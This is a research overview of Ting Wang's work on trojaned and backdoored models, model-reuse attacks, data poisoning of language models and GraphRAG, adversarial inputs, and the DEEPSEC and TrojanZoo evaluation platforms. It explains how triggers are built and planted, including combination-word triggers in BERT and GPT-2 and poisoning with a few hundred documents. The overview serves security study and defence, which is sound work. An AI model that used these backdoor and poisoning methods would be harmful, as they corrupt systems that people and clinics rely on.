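# Ting Wang's research on trojaned models, model reuse and trustworthy machine learning

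## Ting Wang's career and the problem of untrusted models

Ting Wang is a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Much of his research concerns model reuse. Developers often download a model pre-trained by someone else and adapt it for their own systems instead of training one from scratch. This saves time and money, but it makes them dependent on a component that was often made by someone they do not know. They also cannot check the model by reading it, because a neural network consists of millions of numbers rather than instructions a programmer could follow.

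Wang's group studies how attackers can exploit that dependence. It focuses on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours in a model that appear only when a trigger is present, such as a particular input, a pattern or a combination of words. A trojaned model is one that someone has deliberately given a backdoor.

### Career

Wang earned his first degree at Zhejiang University in China and his doctorate at Georgia Tech, according to his departmental page at Stony Brook University. Before Stony Brook, he was an associate professor in Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology. His entry in the dblp bibliography, *Ting Wang 0006* (numbered to distinguish him from others in the field with the same name), also lists undated earlier posts at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights and at Lehigh University. Papers from late 2018 and January 2019 carry his Lehigh address. In mid-2026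 his title was SUNY (State University of New York) Empire Innovation Associate Professor.

Wang came to machine learning from data privacy and network security. The publication list of his ALPS Lab (Algorithmic Learning, Privacy and Security) includes early papers on answering phone users' location queries anonymously and on protecting privacy when publishing patterns mined from a stream of data. He then worked on network faults, botnets and infected machines in company networks, and IBM built one of the fault-detection methods into its products. The first paper on the list with "backdoor" in its title, a 2017 paper with Yujie Ji and Xinyang Zhang, won a best-paper award at a network security conference. His range has since widened again. The *Ting Wang* entry in Stony Brook University's research portal includes 2026 papers on how flattery by language models affects users' trust and on the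 security of GraphRAG, in which a language model draws on a graph of linked facts before answering.

Wang has done much of this work with Shouling Ji's group at Zhejiang University. Wang and Ji have published together since at least 2015, when they and others released an open-source system for analysing passwords, and they were still doing so in 2026. Zhejiang researchers lead some of the papers and Wang's students lead others, so what this report calls Wang's research is partly the joint work of both groups.

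Several of those students went into industry. According to the ALPS Lab, Yujie Ji, Xinyang Zhang and Ren Pang, who led much of the backdoor research, went to Amazon, and Changjiang Li went to the security company Palo Alto Networks. Others went to Google, Meta and Bloomberg. Those in universities include Zhaohan Xi at Binghamton and Tianyu Du at Zhejiang.

Wang's public comments stay close to his technical work. A search found only one press comment, which Penn State published with a study of face-verification services. In it, he observed that security-critical applications had adopted facial authentication while deepfakes, digitally faked images of people, had also advanced. The study found that most of the services did not reliably detect deepfakes. The search found no interview or essay in which Wang takes a position on wider AI risk, such as loss of human control over AI systems, and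 his papers don't provide a basis for inferring one.

### A skin-lesion system and four ways to attack it

Suppose a clinic wants software that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign moles and cancers. It has only a few thousand labelled photographs, too few to train a good image model from scratch, so its developer downloads one that is already trained.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the usual construction in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*. (The lead author is Yujie Ji, then at Lehigh; Shouling Ji is also an author.) The downloaded part is a feature extractor, *f*, which turns a photograph *x* into a list of numbers, *v* = *f*(*x*), that record such things as texture. The developer adds a classifier, *g*, which maps those numbers to a verdict, *y* = *g*(*v*), so the whole system is *g*(*f*(*x*)). The extractor probably learned its features from everyday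 photographs, so the developer fine-tunes the system, training it further on the clinic's own images until its verdicts match the doctors' labels as closely as possible. Partial fine-tuning adjusts only *g*, while full fine-tuning adjusts both *f* and *g*.

An attacker who wants this system to classify a cancer as a mole can interfere at several points, and which defences could work depends on the point chosen.

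In an **adversarial input** attack, the attacker alters the photograph and leaves the model untouched, so inspecting the downloaded extractor for a backdoor would not help. The change is small enough that a doctor would still see a cancer, but it moves the features far enough for the classifier to output "benign".

Two papers from the collaboration with Zhejiang, both led by researchers there, show how general the weakness is. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacks services that judge whether a text is favourable or hostile. It finds the words that most affect the verdict and misspells them slightly or replaces them with near-synonyms. On film reviews, its attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted) was 100% against the services that Amazon and Microsoft then offered. For Amazon's service, it altered 1.2% of the words, or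 two or three in a review of average length. The changes hardly affected human readers, who gave 94.9% of altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered ones. However, an ordinary spelling corrector cut the success rate to 21% against Amazon and 32% against Microsoft. Much of the attack's success therefore depended on misspellings that a simple filter could remove, though the corrector reversed fewer than one in ten of the near-synonym replacements.

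Du, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *SirenAttack*, did the same for sound, adding faint noise to recordings. Against one model that had to tell ten speakers apart, the attack succeeded 99.45% of the time, but the attackers could put their files straight into the system and query it repeatedly for its confidence in each answer. When they built spoken commands against one model and tried them on six other speech-recognition platforms, between 10% and 40% still worked. Listeners correctly identified 92% of the altered commands, against 93.5% of the originals. About half of the listeners reported hearing some noise, though most of those did not attribute it to the recording itself. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the altered audio indistinguishable from the original to human ears.

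In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts the data a system learns from instead of attacking the finished system. Suppose the clinic also gathers training photographs from several outside archives, and someone has relabelled cancers of a certain appearance as moles. Fine-tuning works as intended, but it fits the system to false labels. Li and colleagues use older terms for this distinction, calling attacks that manipulate training data "causative" and attacks that craft inputs for an existing classifier "exploratory".

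Crude poisoning tends to lower overall accuracy, so the clinic may detect it by testing the system on photographs whose labels it trusts. A more careful attacker adds training images that all share some mark and the label "benign", so that the system learns to link the mark to that verdict, which creates a backdoor. Poisoning is therefore one method of making a trojaned model, and the two terms overlap. The clinic is in an even worse position if the poisoning happened while somebody else was training the extractor, because it will probably never see that training data.

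If the extractor is a trojaned model, someone changed its parameters before the clinic downloaded it, so that one chosen input, or any input with a chosen pattern, produces features that the clinic's classifier will classify as a harmless mole. Wang's group uses the term "model-reuse attack" when a tampered pre-trained model makes the system built on it fail on chosen inputs.

The clinic's normal quality check is poor at detecting backdoors. Before putting the system to use, the developer will test it on photographs held back from training and record its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs that contain no trigger. A competent attacker leaves that figure almost unchanged, so a good score is evidence that the system works on ordinary patients but hardly any evidence that it has no backdoor. An attacker using adversarial inputs of the *SirenAttack* kind must also do fresh computation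 for every recording, whereas the maker of a trojaned model does the work once, before the victim has built the system.

Ji and colleagues identify two main points at which such a model can enter a system. During development, a hurried team may pick one of many variants of a popular model without the time or tools to vet it. During maintenance, providers of pre-trained models issue updates as new data arrive, and a team that examined the first version carefully may install the next one without checking it.

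**Malicious code in the model file.** The last attack puts malicious code in the model file itself, so it works regardless of what the model has learned. Many developers store models in pickle, a file format of the programming language Python, and a pickle file can run code when someone loads it. The clinic's extractor might classify lesions perfectly and have no backdoor, and opening the file could still install malware on the clinic's computer.

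This is an ordinary software attack, but the file format it exploits is widely used. According to Purdue University's *Purdue ECE researcher helps develop award-winning tool to make AI model sharing safer* (2025), 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, still used pickle, and users downloaded pickle-based models more than 2.1 billion times a month. *PickleBall* (2025), from a team at Purdue, Columbia and other institutions, describes the award-winning tool. It analyses the software library that produced a model to work out which operations are needed to rebuild the model, then blocks all others during loading. In tests on 336 real and synthetic models, it stopped every malicious one and loaded nearly 80% of the harmless ones.

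A safe loader of this kind would still admit a trojaned extractor, because the backdoor is in the model's parameters and loading those is a legitimate operation. A scan for backdoors may come too late to stop code that runs when the model is loaded, so the clinic needs both checks.

### The CAREER project and "lifelong security"

Wang set out his view of the problem in "Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models", a project funded by the US National Science Foundation through CAREER, its grant programme for early-career academics. Penn State's project page dates it from 15 August 2019 to 31 December 2023, while a copy of the National Science Foundation record lists a budget end date of September 2024.

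The project starts by comparing machine learning with software development. Programmers have long built programs from other people's components, which is quick and convenient but also brings in other people's faults. Machine learning developers now do the same, but with little standardisation, regulation or verification of the components. The abstract lists both model providers and outsiders as possible attackers.

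The comparison understates the problem in one respect. A suspicious programmer can read a component's source code, but Wang (2022), in *CAREER*, a poster for a meeting of the foundation's grant holders, lists as a challenge that a model's many dimensions and non-linear behaviour make it hard to reason about what the model might do. Downloading only from suppliers it trusts surely helps a clinic, but one pre-trained model may contain another, as Ji and colleagues point out, so an honest supplier can pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

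The first of the project's four aims, as Wang proposed it, was to find the necessary conditions and invariant patterns of model-reuse attacks, meaning whatever must be true of every such attack. A defence that looks for an accidental feature of one attack fails once the attacker changes that feature, so it would be far better to look for a pattern that no attacker can avoid. When the project began, it was not known whether such patterns existed.

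On that foundation he planned a chain of tools to detect possible backdoors, pinpoint their triggers and strengthen the affected models. A third aim was a single theory of adversarial models and adversarial inputs. An attacker changes the model in one case and the input in the other, but in the lesion system both attacks try to give a photograph of a cancer features that the classifier classifies as a mole. The attacker can do this by changing the photograph or the function that processes it, and could presumably do a little of each. If so, a defence that assumes only one kind of change may miss a combination. Lastly, Wang promised a testbed for testing attacks and defences against each other, which became the software platform TrojanZoo.

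These aims cover trojaned models and their relation to adversarial inputs. They do not cover code hidden in a model file, and they include data poisoning mainly as a way to plant a backdoor.

The 2022 poster groups the tools under the phrase "lifelong security", the idea that a developer should check for problems at every stage of a system's life because each stage offers different evidence. When the clinic acquires the extractor, it can examine the model in isolation, before anything depends on it, but it does not yet know what system the model will end up in and has presumably never seen the trigger. After integration and fine-tuning, it can test the assembled system, in which the extractor's odd features now lead to actual verdicts. Once the system is in operation, the clinic can monitor incoming photographs and outgoing verdicts. This check comes late, possibly with a patient waiting,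 but it is the only one made when the attacker has to show the trigger. If any check finds a backdoor, a repair step tries to make the model "unlearn" it.

The plan is sensible but would take a lot of resources. Each check will raise some false alarms, and a small clinic may have nobody able to judge them. The poster describes the chain as a design and gives no results for all its parts working together on one system. It does consider adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows which check a model will face builds the backdoor to pass it. Wang proposes running several defences together, so that one might catch a backdoor designed to escape another.

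## How a reused model can carry a backdoor

### One photograph as the trigger

Ji and colleagues asked what an attacker could achieve in a system like the clinic's by altering only the feature extractor, *f*. Their attacker never sees the classifier, *g*, does not know how the developer will fine-tune the system, and has only two relevant photographs. One, *x*₋, shows the lesion the attacker wants the system to misclassify. The other, *x*₊, is an ordinary example of the class the attacker wants the system to choose instead.

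The attacker changes some of the extractor's parameters until the features of *x*₋ resemble those of *x*₊. Only some features matter to a classifier, so the attacker makes noisy copies of each photograph and looks for features that stay large and steady from copy to copy. The attacker then adjusts the parameters that move *x*₋ towards *x*₊ on those features but hardly affect *x*₊. Because the attacker doesn't have the clinic's data, the effect on *x*₊ is the best available clue to how much the change harms the classification of ordinary inputs. The attacker leaves the network's architecture alone, because anyone who read the model's specification would notice a change there.

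The trigger is therefore one particular photograph and its noisy variants, and no sticker or mark would make another patient's cancer look benign. The attack is limited because the attacker must know in advance which picture the system will receive. That is more plausible for someone who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for somebody else than for a lesion that a doctor has yet to photograph. The tests also used artificially altered copies, not second photographs of the same lesion.

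To estimate how many systems such an attack might reach, the researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for machine-learning projects active in 2016. They found 16,167, of which 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular image models. One model family, VGG, appeared in 931. Reuse was clearly concentrated on a few models, but the survey is weaker evidence of danger, because a project that took VGG directly from its original makers ran little risk of this attack.

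The researchers then attacked four systems. The skin-cancer system used Inception.v3, an image model trained on everyday photographs, and 3,239 lesion images in three classes. With an untampered extractor, it classified 77.2% of the test images correctly. With trojaned extractors, and after full fine-tuning, it gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis for 98 of 100 triggers and for every noisy copy of those 98. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 percentage points for everyday photographs and 0.3 for lesions, differences that can arise by chance when the same network is trained twice.

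Results were similar for a system that recognised spoken digits (96% success) and one that verified faces (97%). The fourth system steered a car using three cameras, each with its own extractor. Tampering with the centre camera's extractor alone raised the squared steering error on trigger scenes to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the untampered system.

The 98% figure depends on how many parameters the attacker alters. Success on lesions fell to 80% when the researchers altered too many and to 76% when they altered too few. A real attacker could not compare settings on the clinic's own system, although the same setting worked best for skin, speech and faces. Planting ten triggers at once still worked 90% of the time but lowered clean accuracy on lesions by 1.2 points. After hundreds of rounds of full fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded about 96% of the time. The later TrojanZoo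 comparison tested this finding more widely.

### Two explanations

Ji and colleagues offer one explanation for why tampering can be so precise and another for why the attacker need not know the classifier.

The first is spare capacity. A large network can memorise its entire training set, so it can presumably memorise one more exception, moving the boundary between two classes only near the trigger. The researchers tested this on the face system by removing a quarter or half of the extractor's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns, and retraining what remained. Attack success was 28% higher with the full network than with the half-size one, and the system's accuracy was 13.3% higher.

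That fits the explanation but does not rule out others. The smaller networks were also worse at recognising faces, and a poor extractor may be harder to manipulate for reasons unrelated to memory. A better test would compare networks of different sizes but equal accuracy. It is clearer that, at least in this system, shrinking the model makes the attack harder but also makes the system less accurate. Adding random noise to the skin system's parameters was no better a remedy, since enough noise to cut attack success to 88% also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

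The second explanation concerns the classifier. Let Δ*f* stand for how far tampering moves the trigger's features towards the desired class and away from the true one, and Δ(*g*∘*f*) for the matching shift in the system's final output. Ji and colleagues call a classifier "pseudo-linear" if

Δ(*g*∘*f*) ∝ Δ*f*,

that is, if a shift in the features produces a proportional shift in the output. An attacker who moves the features far enough will then change the verdict, whatever the classifier's details. Developers often add just one layer to a downloaded extractor, so the assumption is reasonable.

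The researchers did not measure this proportionality, but their trials of other classifiers give an indirect check. If pseudo-linearity explains the attack, success should fall as the classifier becomes more complicated. On lesions it was 98% with the usual single layer, 99% with a second layer of the same kind, 94% with a more elaborate "residual" block and 80% with a convolutional layer. On speech it was 96% with the usual classifier and between 91% and 94% with the alternatives. Success mostly fell as predicted, but only the drop to 80% was large. Either all these classifiers were close to linear or linearity matters less than the researchers suppose. In both cases the result is discouraging for the clinic, because 73% of the trojaned skin-cancer extractors worked with every alternative classifier.

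### Triggers made of ordinary words

A trigger tied to one exact input is of little use against software that reads text, because the same passage rarely appears twice. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore built triggers from words that can appear in many passages. They used three language models that developers commonly reused at the time. BERT and XLNet turn text into features for another component, while GPT-2 continues a given text.

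Earlier attacks on language models used rare strings of letters as triggers, which seldom occur by accident but look odd to a reader. A common word looks natural, but it would set off the backdoor in innocent text, and the developer might notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore required a combination, such as two ordinary words that must both be present.

Training a model only on examples that contain both words does not teach it to require both. Each word appears in every example, so the model can learn that either one is enough. When the researchers tested comments containing just one of the two words, BERT classified only 56–57% correctly after partial fine-tuning, and XLNet 20–23%. They then added sentences with one trigger word and the correct answer to the training data. Accuracy on comments with one trigger word rose to 94% for BERT and 98–99% for XLNet. These added sentences teach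 the model to require both words, which also makes it harder for a defender to find the trigger by trying one word at a time.

To hide the words, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to write a sentence that contained them and fit the surrounding text. Human raters gave these sentences 3.84 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.77 for sentences written by people. The raters may have scored them too generously, since one of the paper's examples continues a passage about eclipses with "a massive of frozen light" falling over a forest.

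The attack worked on three tasks:

- **Detecting toxic comments.** BERT and XLNet gave the attacker's chosen verdict on 86–99% of comments with a trigger. Their ability to tell toxic from harmless comments otherwise barely changed.
- **Answering questions about a passage.** The systems took their answer from the inserted trigger sentence in 79–97% of cases. On clean passages, BERT's exact-match score, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, stayed within a point of its original 80%.
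- **Completing text.** After partial fine-tuning, GPT-2 produced toxic language in response to 94–97% of prompts with a trigger and 3–4% of clean prompts.

Full fine-tuning weakened the last result considerably, cutting toxic completions to 74–80%. That is still far too many for a public product, but the drop shows that ordinary training can weaken a backdoor even when the user doesn't know it is there.

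The attack is also harder to hide if the attacker lacks data from the victim's task. For question answering, the researchers prepared a model with questions about news articles and tested it on questions about Wikipedia. The trigger still worked at least 95% of the time, but exact match on clean passages fell from about 80% to 58–59%, so a developer who ran any normal test would reject the model. Moving from Twitter posts to Wikipedia comments was less of a problem. Accuracy on clean comments was about 91%, and the attack succeeded at least 89% of the time.

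The reported success rates probably include some cases in which the system did not clearly malfunction, because the added trigger sentence would also change a sensible reader's answer. The researchers asked people to judge comments for toxicity and answer questions, then asked whether they would change their answers once the trigger sentence was added. They did so in 16% of cases for toxicity and 21% for questions. (The paper's text puts both figures below 20%, which contradicts its own results.)

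### Other places to hide a weakness

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker also needs to guess what the victim will use the model for. When the researchers prepared one copy of BERT to attack both toxic comment detection and question answering, the success rate for making harmless comments look toxic fell from at least 94% to below 50%.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, removed the need to guess. They trained BERT to produce a fixed list of features they had chosen whenever a trigger word appeared often enough. Any classifier that a user adds later will assign that list to one of its classes, so all texts with the trigger end up in the same class. The attacker cannot know in advance which class that will be, so they plant several triggers with very different lists and test them on the finished system. Eight triggers reached 90–95%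 of the classes in four-class tasks, but only 68% in a nine-class task. Fine-tuning on 512,000 examples neutralised the backdoor, but most of the classification datasets the researchers checked on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000.

The group has also attacked models that work on graphs, which are data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the pages of a social network. In *Graph Backdoor* (2020), the trigger is a small cluster of linked items that the attacker's software reshapes to suit each graph. The attack was less effective inside one large network, where it succeeded 69.1% of the time on a set of Facebook pages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also cites Dai and colleagues' objection that the triggers differ markedly from the items they are attached to, whereas neighbours in a graph usually resemble each other. A defender could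 presumably search for that mismatch.

FTrojan, the attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), uses data poisoning. It slightly changes the fine-grained colour variation of a whole image, so that people can barely see the change but the network still learns the pattern. However, *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) points out that the trigger shows up when someone examines the image's frequencies instead of its pixels.

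Two papers on the ALPS Lab publication list concern AutoML, software that designs a network's architecture automatically. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2022) compares such networks with ones designed by people. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (2023) uses the same kind of search as an attack, to find architectures that are easy to exploit from the start. Because the weakness is in the architecture, it would remain even if a user discarded every downloaded parameter and trained the network again.

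In the last two papers, the attacker tampers with the information a model consults rather than the model itself. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for instance between a piece of malware and the technique it uses. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) covers attacks on systems that answer questions from such a graph. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), due to appear at a 2026 security conference, examines GraphRAG, where a language model first builds the graph from a collection of documents.

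They found that GraphRAG resists older poisoning attacks fairly well. Those attacks plant a false answer to one question. The language model may drop such an isolated claim while building the graph, and retrieval favours items with many links. On cybersecurity questions, an older attack succeeded 97.4% of the time against an ordinary retrieval system and 68.4% against GraphRAG. The new attack exploits the links that otherwise protect GraphRAG. It targets a fact on which several questions depend and supplies a false replacement, a plausible reason why the old fact no longer holds, and further false links to support it. Each planted fact affected between 2.3 and 3.4 questions on average.

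| Where the weakness lies | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | Shen and colleagues | 78.3% average success across six triggers, against 31.0% for a rival trojaned model |
| Graph model | *Graph Backdoor* | 92.5–100% success on a ready-made model pre-trained on molecules |
| Image frequencies | *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* | Over 99% success on each of five image datasets |
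| Automatically designed architecture | *On the Security Risks of AutoML* | Automatically designed networks tended to be more vulnerable than hand-designed ones |
| Architecture chosen by an attacker | *The Dark Side of AutoML* | The weakness can survive retraining from scratch |
| Facts in a knowledge graph | *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* | Attackers could steer chosen questions with little effect on others |
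| Documents behind GraphRAG | Liang and colleagues | 75.8–96.4% of targeted questions answered wrongly when GPT-4o wrote the false text |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. For GraphRAG, any wrong answer counts as a success, while the graph and image attacks had to produce one particular output. The attackers' access also ranges from full control of a model to the ability to add a few documents.

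### The threat in 2025 and 2026

Later work on GraphRAG reached similar conclusions. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), another group changed less than 0.05% of the source text and cut the accuracy of answers from 95% to 50%. *KEPo* (2026) confirms that older poisoning attacks do poorly against GraphRAG. It describes a more effective attack that invents a history of how a fact changed, much like the cover stories of Liang and colleagues. None of these attacks requires access to the model. A system that reads public web pages is presumably more exposed than one that uses only documents a company's own staff have checked.

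How much an attacker has to write also matters for backdoors in the model itself. Earlier experiments usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. FTrojan's standard tests altered 5% of the images. In a variant of their attack, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the fine-tuning data instead of tampering with GPT-2 beforehand, and 60–73% of completions were toxic after full fine-tuning. An attacker could not hope to poison anything like those shares of the text used to train a modern language model.

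In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. In their experiments, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the experiments did not settle whether so few documents could plant more harmful behaviour or whether the number stays constant for much larger models. Still, almost anyone could write 250 web pages, so the result matters for any supplier that trains on text from the open web.

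There is much less evidence from systems in real use. Shen and colleagues uploaded clearly labelled trojaned models to Hugging Face, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious. This showed that anyone could publish a trojaned model there, but not that anyone had done so to cause harm. The other attacks in this section were run on systems that researchers built for the purpose, many of them around models that are small and old by current standards. None of these studies documents a case in which a company deployed a model whose parameters contained a criminal's backdoor.

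That gap is hard to interpret, because a victim might never recognise such an attack. If a clinic's software classifies a cancer as a mole, the mistake looks like one of the ordinary errors that the system makes on more than a fifth of images. To detect the attack, someone would have to keep the photograph, suspect the extractor and compare its output with that of an untampered copy.

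## Comparing attacks and defences fairly

Researchers who propose an attack or a defence usually choose the data, the model and the opposing methods for their own tests. The success rates they report therefore can't show which attack is strongest or which defence a developer should use. Wang has helped build two software platforms that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. The first, DEEPSEC, covered adversarial inputs and drew severe criticism. The second, TrojanZoo, covers backdoors.

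### DEEPSEC and Carlini's critique

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle). The DEEPSEC platform includes 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to its web page, Zhejiang University's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. The researchers trained ordinary models, made adversarial inputs that fooled them, and then gave the same inputs to defended versions of the models. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective and that the methods for detecting adversarial inputs performed about equally well.

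Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, rejected nearly all of this. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), he called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared.

The most serious objection is that Ling and colleagues made their adversarial inputs against undefended models and then replayed them against defended ones, so they never ran an attack directly on a defended model. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a discussion thread on DEEPSEC's code page, Carlini compares this to building a computer that stores its numbers in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because nobody had yet rewritten the malware. DEEPSEC's tests do show whether attacks carry over from one model to another, which is useful, but that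 is a much weaker claim than that the defences work.

Carlini also objected to averaging results across attacks. An attacker picks whichever attack works, so a defence should be judged by its worst result. DEEPSEC highlighted the defence with the best average on CIFAR10, although earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than a rival. The averages also mixed attacks with different limits on how they may alter an image. A score of 60% therefore means that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a type of limit at random and then an attack at random, which no real attacker would do.

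Carlini also examined the code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. One simple attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC's results, but 66% of the time when Carlini re-implemented it and ran it on the same model. The flawed defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial inputs so that it learns to resist them. Ling and colleagues used a smaller model than the defence's inventors specified, trained it for 20 rounds instead of 83 and mixed in clean images. They found that a weaker form of adversarial training did better, which contradicted earlier results.

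The remaining faults are in the design and the statistics:

- **No measure of chance.** Carlini ran one of DEEPSEC's attacks 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Many of the differences between attacks in the paper could therefore be noise.
- **Different images for different attacks.** One attack seemed to beat another against adversarial training, by 39% to 16.3%. But the 39% came from only 134 images and the 16.3% from 1,000, so the "weaker" attack fooled the defended model about 163 times and the "stronger" one about 52 times.
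- **Excessive changes to the images.** Some tests let the attacker alter each pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. In one case, attackers with a larger allowance did worse than attackers with a smaller one, which should be impossible.
- **Defences tested outside their purpose.** Several defences promise protection only against small changes of a stated kind. DEEPSEC tested them against other kinds as well.

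The owner of DEEPSEC's code page replied in the thread that the paper had stated early on its assumption that the attacker knows the model but not the defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best possible. That is true, so a defence that survives testing may still be weak. But it doesn't justify leaving adaptive attacks out, because one that succeeds proves a weakness. Running an existing attack directly on a defended model also takes no special skill. Carlini answered that the paper should then limit its conclusions to attacks carried over from other models, and reported that a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences withstand attackers with full access.

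The researchers do not appear to have published a correction. A note on the code page mentions that they reorganised the code to make it more readable, but no change to the results. The *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to 21 May 2019. In January 2026 Zhejiang University's page still offered "Version 0.0" and did not mention the critique.

This suggests that testing a defence fairly means attacking the defended model itself, adapting the attack to the defence, reporting the worst result, repeating the runs, and checking any re-implementation against the original. Even reviewers at a leading conference can miss failures to do this. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined Sabre, a defence accepted by the same conference five years after DEEPSEC. Correcting one line of the evaluation code cut Sabre's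 accuracy on adversarial inputs to 0%. Sabre's makers then added a new component, and correcting one line of it reduced accuracy to below the baseline.

### Changing the input and changing the model

DEEPSEC dealt only with altered inputs, and most research at the time treated those separately from altered models. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treated them as two routes to one goal. This is the link that the CAREER project set out to explain. Let *x* be the photograph the attacker submits, *θ* the model's parameters and ℓ a measure of how far the model's output is from the class *t* that the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for

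min ℓ(*x*, *t*; *θ*), with *x* within ε of the original photograph and *θ* within δ of the original model.

If δ is zero, the attacker can change only the photograph, which gives an ordinary adversarial input. If ε is zero, the attacker can change only the model, as in the model-reuse attack of 2018. A backdoor with a visible trigger involves changing both, since adding the trigger changes the photograph.

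Changing the photograph more makes the tampering easier to see, while changing the model more affects its results for other patients. Pang and colleagues found that a small increase in one of these problems could greatly reduce the other. On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the image change needed by an attack on the input alone cut side effects on other images by about half, compared with an attack on the model alone. On CIFAR10, accepting 10% of the side effects cut the necessary image change by 37%.

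They explain this with geometry. To misclassify an unaltered photograph, the attacker must push the boundary between two classes outwards until it surrounds that photograph, and any other input inside the resulting bulge changes class too. Moving the photograph part of the way towards the boundary allows a shallower bulge. An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a slightly shallower bulge has a far smaller volume. Taken literally, this argument predicts that a 5% move should remove nearly all the side effects, but in the experiment it removed only about half, so the argument seems to predict the direction of the effect correctly but overestimate its size.

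The reduction in accuracy loss on traffic signs was also small in absolute terms. Tampering with the model alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points, so a tester would hardly notice if an attacker halved that loss. Halving the loss would matter more on the paper's subset of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, where it was 3.83 points.

The two routes also strengthen each other. For skin lesions, the researchers capped the loss from each route at a fifth of what an attack using that route alone would incur. Changing only the image gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis an average confidence of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave about 0.4. Optimising both together gave more than 0.8. This is more than the two separate results added together, though some gain was inevitable because an attacker who can change both can do at least as well as one who can change only one.

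A clinic that checks only photographs or only models is therefore in a weak position. On the ImageNet subset, as the attacker shifted effort from the model to the image, one detector of altered models went from catching 63% of attacks to 44%, while one detector of altered images went from 17% to 53%. Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. After the researchers retrained the lesion models in this way, ordinary adversarial inputs succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a much smaller change to the image. (The paper puts the difference at two orders of magnitude, although its own limits differ by a factor of 30.)

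In 2024, Guanhong Tao and colleagues reported 315 backdoors in 54 normally trained models, which complicates the distinction between the two routes. Nobody had tampered with these models, so by Pang and colleagues' definition an attacker who uses such a weakness is making adversarial inputs. Yet one pattern works on many images, as a planted trigger does. The distinction still matters for deciding whether a supplier acted maliciously, but an inspector who has only the finished model may be unable to draw it. Benchmarks usually score a defence on how well it separates trojaned models from clean ones, so they would penalise a defence for correctly reporting a natural backdoor in a "clean" model.

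### TrojanZoo

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the testbed planned in the CAREER project. By February 2022 the testbed included 8 attacks, 14 defences, 6 metrics for attacks and 10 for defences, all for image classification. Most earlier studies reported only the attack success rate and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The added metrics include the model's confidence in its wrong answers, a defence's false alarms and running time, and how closely a defence's reconstructed trigger matches the real one.

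Nearly all the attacks pursue the same general objective. Let *F* be the whole system, extractor and classifier together, and let *x* ⊕ *r* be a clean image *x* with the trigger *r* added. The attacker chooses the parameters of *F*, and sometimes the trigger as well, to minimise the average of

ℓ(*F*(*x* ⊕ *r*), *t*) + λ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*).

The first term is small when the model assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's class *t*, and the second is small when it assigns clean images to their correct class *y*. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed.

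The platform showed how much a published success rate depends on the test conditions. With a small opaque trigger on ImageNet pictures, all eight attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time. With a larger but faint trigger, six of the seven attacks that could still run fell to about 12%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance among ten classes. The seventh was IMC, the joint attack from *A Tale of Evil Twins*, which still succeeded 96.6% of the time. A researcher who tested only opaque triggers could therefore truthfully report that their attack matched IMC.

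Fine-tuning also separated the attacks. The 2018 model-reuse study had found that its backdoors survived full fine-tuning almost intact. Pang and colleagues tested five other attacks on CIFAR10, using faint triggers:

| Attack | Success without fine-tuning | After partial fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 72.4% | 72.3% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 89.6% | 27.1% |
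| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2% | 77.0% | 12.4% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 100% | 99.9% | 88.7% |

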